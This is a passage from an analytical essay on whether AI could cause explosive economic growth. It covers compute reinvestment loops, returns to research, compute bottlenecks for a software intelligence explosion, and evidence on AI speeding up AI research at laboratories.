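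In Davidson and colleagues' model, research improves both software and hardware, higher output funds more research, and growth can explode. Compute could also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues warn that its rapid growth may not last, because chips are improving more slowly than they used to. If compute growth fell to 5 percent a year, output growth in the fully automated economy would fall to 6.6 percent with β at 3.1. If compute stopped growing, technology would still improve, but its percentage growth rate would keep falling.

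## What happens when output pays for more compute

In Restrepo's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever happens to the rest of the economy. In reality, firms buy chips out of income, so a larger economy can buy more of them. The effect of this feedback depends on what else improves as the economy grows. The fully automated economy discussed earlier, where output is proportional to compute, shows why. For now, we assume that chips never wear out.

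### From steady growth to a singularity

Suppose a dollar's worth of chips produces 25 cents of output a year, and the economy spends 20 percent of its output on more chips. Each dollar's worth then pays for another 5 cents' worth every year, so compute and output both grow by 5 percent a year. In general, if s is the share of output that buys compute and v is the yearly output of a dollar's worth of compute:

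growth rate of compute = s × v

If s and v are constant, so is the growth rate. Doubling the share of output spent on chips would double the growth rate to 10 percent, but growth would still be exponential.

It could be very fast all the same. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with constant returns and no technological progress, output pays for both AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the hardware for one AI worker costs no more than:

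s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the share of output that goes into investment of both kinds. If it is 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000 per AI worker, which is also the paper's estimate of the cost of hardware that matches the brain. The model therefore only just reaches the 30 percent mark. The limit would fall to $5,600 if the economy invested only 10 percent of output, and rise to $42,000 if it invested 41 percent.

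Suppose chips get cheaper, so that the compute a dollar buys rises by 37 percent a year (continuously compounded, like the other rates in these examples). Then v and the growth rate of compute also rise by 37 percent a year. The growth rate goes from 5 percent to about 32 percent in five years and to 202 percent in ten. Growth accelerates without limit, but there is no singularity, because the growth rate is finite at every date.

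Falling chip prices can keep raising the growth rate only if everything else that production needs gets cheaper too. Restrepo uses "compute" to mean a bundle that includes energy and machines. If chips make up half the cost of that bundle and the price of the other half never falls, even free chips would only halve the total cost. The growth rate could then rise from 5 percent to at most 10 percent.

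Finally, let compute do research as well, with chip prices constant again. Technology, Z, multiplies what each unit of compute produces, so better technology lets the same compute pay for more chips. With c as a constant that combines the share of output spent on chips, their price and the share of compute used for production, the two equations are:

growth rate of compute = c × Z

growth rate of Z = b × θ × Q × Z^(−β)

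The second is Restrepo's research equation, unchanged. By the first equation, the growth rate of compute rises at the same percentage rate as Z. By the second, the growth rate of Z rises at a percentage rate equal to the growth rate of compute minus β times the growth rate of Z. Over time the two growth rates approach a fixed ratio, which means that both must rise at the same percentage rate:

growth rate of Z = growth rate of compute − β × growth rate of Z

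So technology grows 1/(1 + β) times as fast as compute. Let g be the growth rate of compute, which is no longer constant. It rises at the percentage rate g/(1 + β), and therefore:

dg/dt = g² / (1 + β)

This means that 1/g falls by 1/(1 + β) every year. When 1/g reaches zero, g is infinite, so:

time left = (1 + β) / g

With β at 3.1 and compute initially growing by 20 percent a year, the singularity is about 20 years away. Compute growth reaches 39 percent after ten years and 75 percent after 15. If β were 7, as for some crops, the singularity would be 40 years away. A higher β postpones the singularity, but no positive β prevents it, because every improvement in technology, however hard to find, permanently raises the growth rate of compute. In Restrepo's economy, technology growth levels off because compute growth doesn't depend on technology.

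The table compares the three economies when compute growth starts at 5 percent.

| Economy | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output buys compute | 5% | 5% | 5% | Constant |
| Output buys compute, and chips get cheaper | 32% | 202% | Over 8,000% | Rises without limit |
| Output buys compute, and compute does research (β = 3.1) | 5.3% | 5.7% | 6.6% | Singularity after 82 years |

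The economy heading for a singularity hardly changes in two decades, while the one with ever cheaper chips soon grows at implausibly high rates, even though it never reaches a singularity.

Restrepo's arithmetic still holds in the economy that does its own research, since infinite output requires infinite compute. But the economy now produces that compute itself, so the explosion in compute follows from the model and is no longer a separate requirement. Anyone who objects that an explosion needs too much compute therefore has to point to a more specific obstacle, such as a fixed factor that stops money from buying more chips.

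#### Chips that wear out

Real chips wear out or become obsolete within years. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives a proof that this does not change the condition for a singularity. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced the proof when Jones asked it to replace a faulty argument in a paper he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. The economist Philip Trammell had found the error.

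In that model, machines do a share m of the tasks in making goods and a share n of the tasks in research. If technology multiplies output one for one, there is a singularity when:

n / (β × (1 − m)) > 1

The left-hand side is the gain from one pass through the feedback loop, in which better technology leads to more capital and more capital to better technology. Wear removes a constant fraction of the capital each year, but the feedback grows more than in proportion to the capital, so it eventually exceeds the loss from wear.

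In Jones's version, people still do some of the production, so there is always some output to rebuild the capital stock. A fully automated economy lacks that protection. If its chips lost 20 percent of their value to wear each year and output paid to replace only 15 percent, compute would shrink, and research could stall before technology improved enough to reverse the decline. Wear can keep the loop from starting, but it can't stop one that is well under way.

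### The argument from increasing returns

Economists knew of this result long before the current AI boom. In 2001 Robin Hanson added machine intelligence to a standard growth model and found that growth rose from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computers improve. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

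Erdil and Besiroglu argued in 2023 that if AI replaces human workers, growth will speed up as the economy gets larger. Ideas give the economy increasing returns, but reinvesting output can't increase the number of workers. If AI does their work instead, every input can grow with output.

They also showed how much room for error the argument has. Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to a power k, where capital includes compute and k may be below 1. Growth is hyperbolic if:

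k + λ/β > 1

Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/β at 0.32 for the US economy, so k only has to exceed 0.68. If k were 0.95, growth would fade without research but explode with it. An input in fixed supply, such as land, could earn almost a third of all income without preventing the explosion, as long as its share of income stayed constant.

Erdil and Besiroglu support the underlying theory by noting that growth accelerated along with population and stopped accelerating once population growth slowed. They add that the highest sustained growth rates have been around 3 percent a year, close to the highest rates of population growth. These patterns fit the theory that the number of researchers limits growth, but other explanations, such as better institutions, are also possible, and none of this evidence involves machines doing the research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation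 followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The Foundation for American Innovation replied that reports like theirs were useful thought experiments but limited in method.

### Several loops at once

The three-step model has one kind of technology, which makes everything more productive. The model that Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published in May 2026 has several. In their "innovation network", progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others. Better chips and better algorithms both increase the number of AI workers an economy can run, and those workers can then improve chips, algorithms or anything else. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. In the economic loop, AI workers also raise output, which pays for more chips.

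Whether these loops lead to an explosion depends on the returns to research in each field, which is λ/β in the notation used earlier. If the return is 1, doubling research effort for good eventually doubles the level of the technology. Davidson and colleagues use these values:

- About 1 for software, so doubling the effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency.
- 5 for hardware, so doubling the effort eventually makes chips 32 times as good for the money.
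- 0.32 for technology in general, so doubling the effort eventually improves it by 25 percent.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the explosion condition depends only on these returns, labour's present share of income and the share of tasks that AI has taken over from people in each sector. In a simplified version of the model, growth explodes if a 1 percent rise in the number of AI workers eventually leads to a further rise of more than 1 percent, because each round of feedback is then larger than the last.

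Let f be the automated share of the tasks in a sector. A 1 percent increase in AI workers raises the sector's total labour by f percent. The four effects are:

- Software research: more effort improves algorithms, which adds 1 × f percent to the number of AI workers.
- Hardware research: cheaper compute adds 5 × f percent.
- General research: technology improves by 0.32 × f percent, which raises output. The extra output pays for more machines, which raise output further. If labour earns 65 percent of income, the final increase is 0.32/0.65, or about 0.5 × f percent, and compute rises with it.
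- Production of goods and services: output first rises by 0.65 × f percent. Once the economy has built more machines to match, it is f percent higher, and so is compute.

Growth is explosive if the four contributions add up to more than 1 percent. The table shows how much automation each sector would need for explosive growth if it were the only sector with any automation.

| Sector | Contribution | Automation needed in that sector alone |
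|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 × f | 100%, and then only just at the threshold |
| Hardware research | 5 × f | 20% |
| General research | 0.5 × f | Not enough even at 100% |
| Goods and services | 1 × f | 100%, and then only just at the threshold |

If every sector has the same automated share f, the contributions add up to 7.5 × f, and growth explodes once f exceeds about 13 percent. This threshold, the 20 percent threshold for hardware and the knife-edge for software all match the results that Davidson and colleagues report.

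If only production is fully automated, the economy just reinvests its output and grows exponentially at a constant rate. Fully automating general research as well brings the total to 1.5, which is why the three-step model ended in a singularity. In a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. Davidson and colleagues' result for hardware is an exception.

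The first few percentage points of automation raise growth only a little, but the next few raise it a great deal. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent would make growth explosive.

An economy just above the threshold could still take many decades to reach a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite. In one set of simulations, this takes about 16 years with 15 percent automation in every sector, and about nine years with 20 percent. It takes less than six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else.

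An earlier Forethought essay, which drew on mathematical work that Halperin and Houlden were preparing, estimated the chance that each loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The software estimate is consistent with a return of about 1. The chip production estimate is harder to reconcile with the finished model, in which production alone only just reaches the threshold.

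### What the 13 percent depends on

Hardware research contributes 5 of the total return of 7.5. That 5 corresponds to the β of 0.2 for chips during the decades of Moore's law. If future chip research had a return of 1, like software, the threshold for automation in every sector would rise from 13 to 29 percent. Without improvement in software or hardware, it would be 67 percent. Jones's condition gives the same 67 percent if machines already do 35 percent of production tasks and AI takes over the same share of research as of the remaining production tasks.

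An even more important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is exactly 1. A task's share of income then never changes, so AI workers contribute as much to growth when they are plentiful as when they are rare. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out the weak links that Jones and Tonetti emphasise, which appear when σ is below 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5, AI does 13.3 percent of tasks, and each automated task gets as much labour as each task done by people. A 1 percent increase in AI workers then raises total labour by 0.133 percent, which is just enough to reach the threshold. Once each automated task has ten times as many AI workers, another 1 percent increase raises total labour by only 0.015 percent, so the feedback is about a ninth of what an explosion requires.

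Davidson and colleagues answer that AI will keep taking over new tasks, and show that fast enough automation can offset this effect. In the example, the automated share would have to reach about 61 percent by the time AI workers were ten times as plentiful per task, and 94 percent by the time they were 100 times as plentiful. So with weak links, automation must keep spreading quickly after it passes 13 percent, until people do almost nothing essential.

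The six-year simulation leaves out these bottlenecks too, and its authors call it a back-of-the-envelope calibration. It is good evidence that the loops could be strong but poor evidence about dates. The formula itself is more useful, because it identifies what researchers would need to measure, above all the return to hardware research when AI does the work and the speed at which AI takes on new tasks. (Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, like Jones, but did this research at the University of Virginia.)

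### Whether people would keep saving

The simulations also assume investment rates of 41 and 25 percent of output. Erdil and Besiroglu regard 20 percent as in line with Western history and well below the saving rates of Japan, China and Singapore. The 25 percent rate is therefore fairly ordinary and the 41 percent rate is closer to East Asian experience, but most investment today pays for houses, roads and ordinary equipment rather than chips.

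People who expect to be much richer soon have a reason to consume more now. On the other hand, a high return rewards them for waiting. In standard theory, a household balances the two so that its consumption grows at the rate (return − ρ)/γ, where ρ is again the rate of time preference and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. In the economy that only reinvests its output, the return is v and consumption grows at the rate s × v. The share of output that people choose to save is therefore:

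s = (1 − ρ/v) / γ

If v is 25 percent and ρ is 2 percent, people save 92 percent of output when γ is 1, 46 percent when it is 2 and 23 percent when it is 4. As the return rises, the saving rate approaches 1/γ. People save somewhat less on the way to a singularity because they expect better technology to make them richer anyway. With β at 3.1, the saving rate on that path approaches about 40 percent when γ is 2 and 20 percent when it is 4.

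So the assumed investment rates are high but not unreasonable, and lower saving would delay the singularity without preventing it. Erdil and Besiroglu note that saving might also stay high because AI could concentrate wealth among people who already save a lot.

Falling chip prices can make it more profitable to wait before buying. If prices fall as in the earlier example, a dollar's worth of chips initially loses value at a rate of about 37 cents a year. Those chips earn only 25 cents a year at first, so an investor seeking a profit would not buy them. Investors would do better to wait a little over a year, until chips are cheap enough that a dollar's worth earns about 39 cents a year, which covers the loss in value and a 2 percent return. Faster improvement makes new chips more productive, but it also makes existing chips lose value faster.

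### A loop through data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives a singularity from a model with no research. Firms produce data as a by-product of doing a task, and the data make machines better at that task. Returns to data diminish because machine productivity is proportional to the amount of data raised to a power η, which is below 1. With η at 0.2, doubling the data makes machines only 15 percent more productive.

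If the stock of capital is fixed, automation eventually becomes very slow, even when tasks are complements and nearly all of them end up automated. With η at 0.2, the share of tasks left to people falls in proportion to time raised to the power −0.25, so halving that share requires the process to run 16 times as long. People keep doing a long tail of tasks because machines are still too inefficient at them to be worth the cost.

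The outcome is quite different if output also pays for more capital. Ignore wear once more, and suppose a fixed share of output becomes capital. Since all output generates data, capital and data grow in proportion to each other. In the fully automated economy:

output = data^η × capital, which is proportional to capital^(1 + η)

Capital's growth rate is therefore proportional to capital^η, so it rises as capital grows. Capital follows the growth equation with an exponent above 1. In this equation, capital becomes infinite after 1/(η × current growth rate of capital), or 25 years if η is 0.2 and capital is now growing by 20 percent a year. Neither loop would explode alone, since reinvestment gives steady growth and data give ever slower progress.

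Farboodi and colleagues prove the result for a harder case, in which capital wears out, the tasks are strong complements and households choose how much to save. In their model, machines gradually become good enough to replace people task by task. This answers part of the worry about weak links, because the model doesn't assume that people are easy to replace in the economy as a whole. But the proof assumes that enough data would let machines do every task, which is the point in dispute.

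The singularity result also relies on data that never go out of date and that producers share freely. If an insurer kept its claims records private, they might do very little to improve a competitor's system. And the ten-millionth routine claim might add no new information, in which case the returns to data would fall faster than a power law implies and the singularity could disappear.

### Letting a planner decide

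The models so far either fix investment or include little engineering detail about AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combines the loop with estimates of how AI systems improve. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more kinds of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each one. These workers raise output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

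In the model, building too fast is expensive and research has diminishing returns. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also holds general technology constant. It explains that letting AI improve technology across the economy would often lead to hyperbolic growth and infinite consumption, which the planner's calculation cannot easily handle. GATE therefore has no singularity largely because of how Epoch AI built it. Once AI has automated everything, the model approaches steady growth, like the economy that only reinvests its output.

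Growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year, or roughly 6 to 60 percent. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe how it depends on the share of tasks that AI is able to do:

| Share of tasks AI could do | Growth of world output |
|---|---|
| 30%, default settings | Over 20% a year |
| 50–70%, default settings | Over 30% a year |
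| 40%, with added frictions | 12% a year |

Growth becomes explosive around full automation even with three frictions combined: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt whether AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks.

Unlike Davidson and colleagues' main calculation, GATE includes weak links. Their default strength corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Potlogea and Ho report that stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent the acceleration. But in the model, software alone can do any human task, without robots or other equipment, which removes one of the main reasons to expect weak links.

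The default settings also give 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that its outputs are conditional results, not forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general dynamics. So the growth rates are best read as illustrating how much investment could do if the planner's beliefs about AI were right.

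Those beliefs would lead the planner to invest far more in AI than the market does. In 2025, it would have spent $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Adding two of the frictions, limited returns to developers and uncertainty among investors, lowers this only to about 15 percent of output. The Stargate project, one of the largest plans at the time, had commitments of $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot identify the main reason for the gap, but they see it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as much evidence that the model overstates the returns, because investors have strong reasons to look for profits of that size and the model leaves out robots, scarce data and competition between AI companies.

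### Who pays for compute today

For the loop to sustain itself, the output that compute adds has to pay for the next round of compute. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported that November in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Customers therefore covered slightly less than half of its adjusted operating costs, and the rest had to come from investors or lenders. OpenAI's accounts don't describe the whole industry, because large technology companies also build data centres with profits from advertising, software and other established businesses.

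In a growth model, it doesn't matter whether a dollar for chips comes from a subscriber or a pension fund, because both dollars are part of the economy's output. But the source affects how long the spending can continue. Investors pay now because they expect AI to earn the money back later, so they will eventually stop if the extra output does not appear. Revenue is better evidence that AI is generating the output to pay for more compute, but it is imperfect because customers may have just switched from another product.

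Reinvested growth explains very little of the present expansion of compute. If the compute that a dollar buys rises about 45 percent a year, as in the earlier example, spending must grow about 2.3-fold a year for the stock of chips to grow 3.3-fold. World output grows by only a few percent a year, so nearly all the growth in spending must come from spending a larger share of output on compute, and that share is limited.

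Epoch AI's announcement of GATE describes investing 10 percent of world output in compute as roughly a 50-fold increase, which implies that the share was about 0.2 percent in early 2025. At the pace just calculated, the share would reach 10 percent in about five years. If it then stopped rising while output kept growing by 3 percent a year, the amount of compute purchased would grow by about 49 percent a year. To keep the stock of chips more than tripling every year, output would have to grow by nearly 130 percent a year, or chips would have to get cheaper much faster.

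## Whether better algorithms can replace more compute

If the world's stock of chips never grew, technology and output in Restrepo's model would grow ever more slowly in the long run. But AI systems could still become more capable if their software kept improving, and the improved systems could do more research on software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this process could keep accelerating. In Tadepalli's simulations, which also held chips and human researchers fixed, the process kept accelerating about half the time.

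An explosion of this kind would contradict Restrepo's premise that the compute needed for each type of work, α, settles at a fixed value above zero. If α could fall towards zero, a fixed stock of chips could do an unlimited amount of work.

### Software research that feeds on itself

With AI labour (Q × S) in place of researchers, Jones's equation for progress in algorithms becomes:

growth rate of S = (Q × S)^λ × S^(−β)

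β measures how quickly better algorithms get harder to find. With Q fixed, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). It rises as algorithms improve if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1.

Forethought gives the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If this pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take two months, three months, and four and a half months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers per doubling rises less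 than twofold each time.

Historical estimates of the return range from below 1 to well above it. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. With a return of 1.4, if the first doubling takes a month, infinitely many doublings would take less than six months in total. With a return of 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last. These estimates include researchers as the only input, so they may attribute to researchers progress that came partly from more compute.

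Progress could be very fast for a while even with a return below 1. If the return is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought expects a fast start because the chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computing to do what a person does in one second. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

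If α has a floor, the explosion would end when α reached it. Suppose algorithms can become at most 1,000 times as efficient as they were when AI took over the research, which is about ten doublings. With a return of 1.4 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would reach that limit in about five months, or somewhat later if progress slowed. The existing chips could then do 1,000 times as much work as before. Achieving the same gain by adding chips would take almost six years if the stock grew 3.3-fold a year. After that limit, only more compute could increase the amount of AI work, as Restrepo assumes. His long-run result would still hold, but it would leave out the few months when AI work grew fastest.

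Nobody knows the minimum compute that AI would need with the best possible algorithms. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses an estimate that extrapolates from the rules for dividing training compute between model size and data. The estimate implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this estimate.

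### Whether research would run out of experiments

The equation above treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which uses compute. If the number of chips is fixed and clever thinking can't replace experiments, millions of AI researchers could be left waiting to use the same machines.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the standard economic formula to this problem. The table shows how fast software progresses, relative to its starting speed, when thinking increases and compute stays fixed. The calculation assumes that thinking and compute start out equally important, and it leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find.

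| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times as much thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI pointed out that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would speed up progress only five- or sixfold. Progress would then slow again as ideas got harder to find.

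Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a fixed stock of chips still permits an explosion:

- If σ is above 1, the return to research, λ/β, must exceed 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, the return must exceed 1 divided by the share of research that thinking contributes.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

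In the middle case, the return required depends on compute's share of the input to AI research. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use a share of about 20 percent, which is capital's share of the input in research organisations as inferred from payrolls. The return would then have to exceed 1.25. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If compute accounts for the rest, the return must exceed 3, which is higher than most historical estimates.

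#### What four laboratories' spending implies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by buying far more compute per employee. If wages double relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rises by a factor of 6 when σ is 2.58, but only by a factor of 1.4 when σ is 0.5.

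Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which implies that thinking and compute are good substitutes, so an explosion on fixed chips is possible if the return to research is high enough. But when they count experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers contributes nothing unless they can also run more experiments, so the software explosion fails.

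The two results differ because leading models grew so quickly. A unit of compute became cheaper, but an experiment close in size to the leading models needed many more units, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Spending a larger share on something as it gets cheaper suggests that it is a good substitute for other inputs, while doing so as it gets more expensive suggests that the company can't do without it.

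Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. The baseline uses better data, but taking the size of training runs into account changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

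#### Forethought's case against a strict bottleneck

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the leading models. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which weakens a sceptic's possible objection that only experiments of that size matter.

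This is a good argument against a σ of zero. It is weaker against a σ of 0.8, because the number of researchers grew rapidly at the same time and could have made up for the missing experiments.

Forethought also points out that economists' estimates of σ come from adding workers, whereas AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but manufacturing data don't cover this kind of improvement.

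Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If so, as the table shows, limited compute would slow progress only moderately at first, and much more once AI systems did 100,000 times as much thinking as people do. Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software explosion, meaning that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

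Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could get better evidence by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

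### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The single number used so far for algorithmic efficiency poorly describes how language models improved, because it assumes that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together they made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this scale, even including the switch from older "LSTM" networks to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

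Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated that, with the compute used to train notable models in 2023, switching to the Transformer made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain. In very small training runs, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law delivers in a decade.

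Past algorithmic progress may overstate how much better algorithms could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because much of what looked like a steady stream of new algorithms came from using a few old ones at ever larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of training compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, even to a million, adds nothing unless training compute also increases.

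Algorithms that work best at large scale may also be harder to discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Some algorithms might even improve large models while making small ones worse, and AI researchers limited to small experiments would then reject them.

Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 352 is uncertain because they extrapolated it over several orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. Their study also ends in 2023 and leaves out newer methods such as training models to reason.

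Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that most past progress in this kind of training depended on growing compute. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if their size had stayed fixed. Even that slower progress came almost entirely from the Transformer.

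But Forethought argues that this could make a software explosion either less or more likely. Each increase in scale may open up a new set of possible algorithms, and researchers have had little time to explore those that work at today's scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to ever larger training runs because those were the runs they were planning. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

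Nobody has yet tested either possibility at the scale of a leading laboratory, so for now the historical record is better evidence. It suggests that estimates of the return to research are too high for a world without new chips, because they come from decades in which compute kept growing.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much a more capable AI model speeds up the research that leads to the next one. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

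return to research × gain in research per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

They use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both appear to have tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the gain from better algorithms. This is the slope of a line relating models' scores to the logarithm of their training compute, and it means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The remaining number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

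Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff more recently reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts the current figure at roughly 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold gain.

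Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and small changes in it can reverse the conclusion:

- The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate and probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain gives only 4 percent per point.
- The gain applies to people's work, which is only part of research, so research as a whole must have sped up by less.
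- If the return to research is 1.8 instead of 1, the threshold falls below 9 percent. That value is within the range of the image recognition estimates.
- The figure of 9 percent is an average, and AI's usefulness for research has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the recent figure would already be about 15 percent.
- The value of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does. If algorithms pay off mainly at large scale, it is too high for a world with fixed chips.

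So the calculation is weak evidence that the threshold lies ahead, and even weaker evidence about how far ahead it is. Laboratories could improve the calculation by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI assistance. There are no public data on spending on AI assistance. Its share of the total may be changing quickly, since OpenAI reported that the part of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

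### AI systems doing AI research

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, the closest look at a laboratory so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

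METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. If so, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. This is good evidence that the feedback exists. It doesn't show that the feedback could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, because AI companies' compute and staff have kept growing, and the pace could double once and then stay constant.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by July.

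Cunningham and colleagues draw on tests of particular research skills in recent system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. The models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but they had low pass rates on complex debugging problems.

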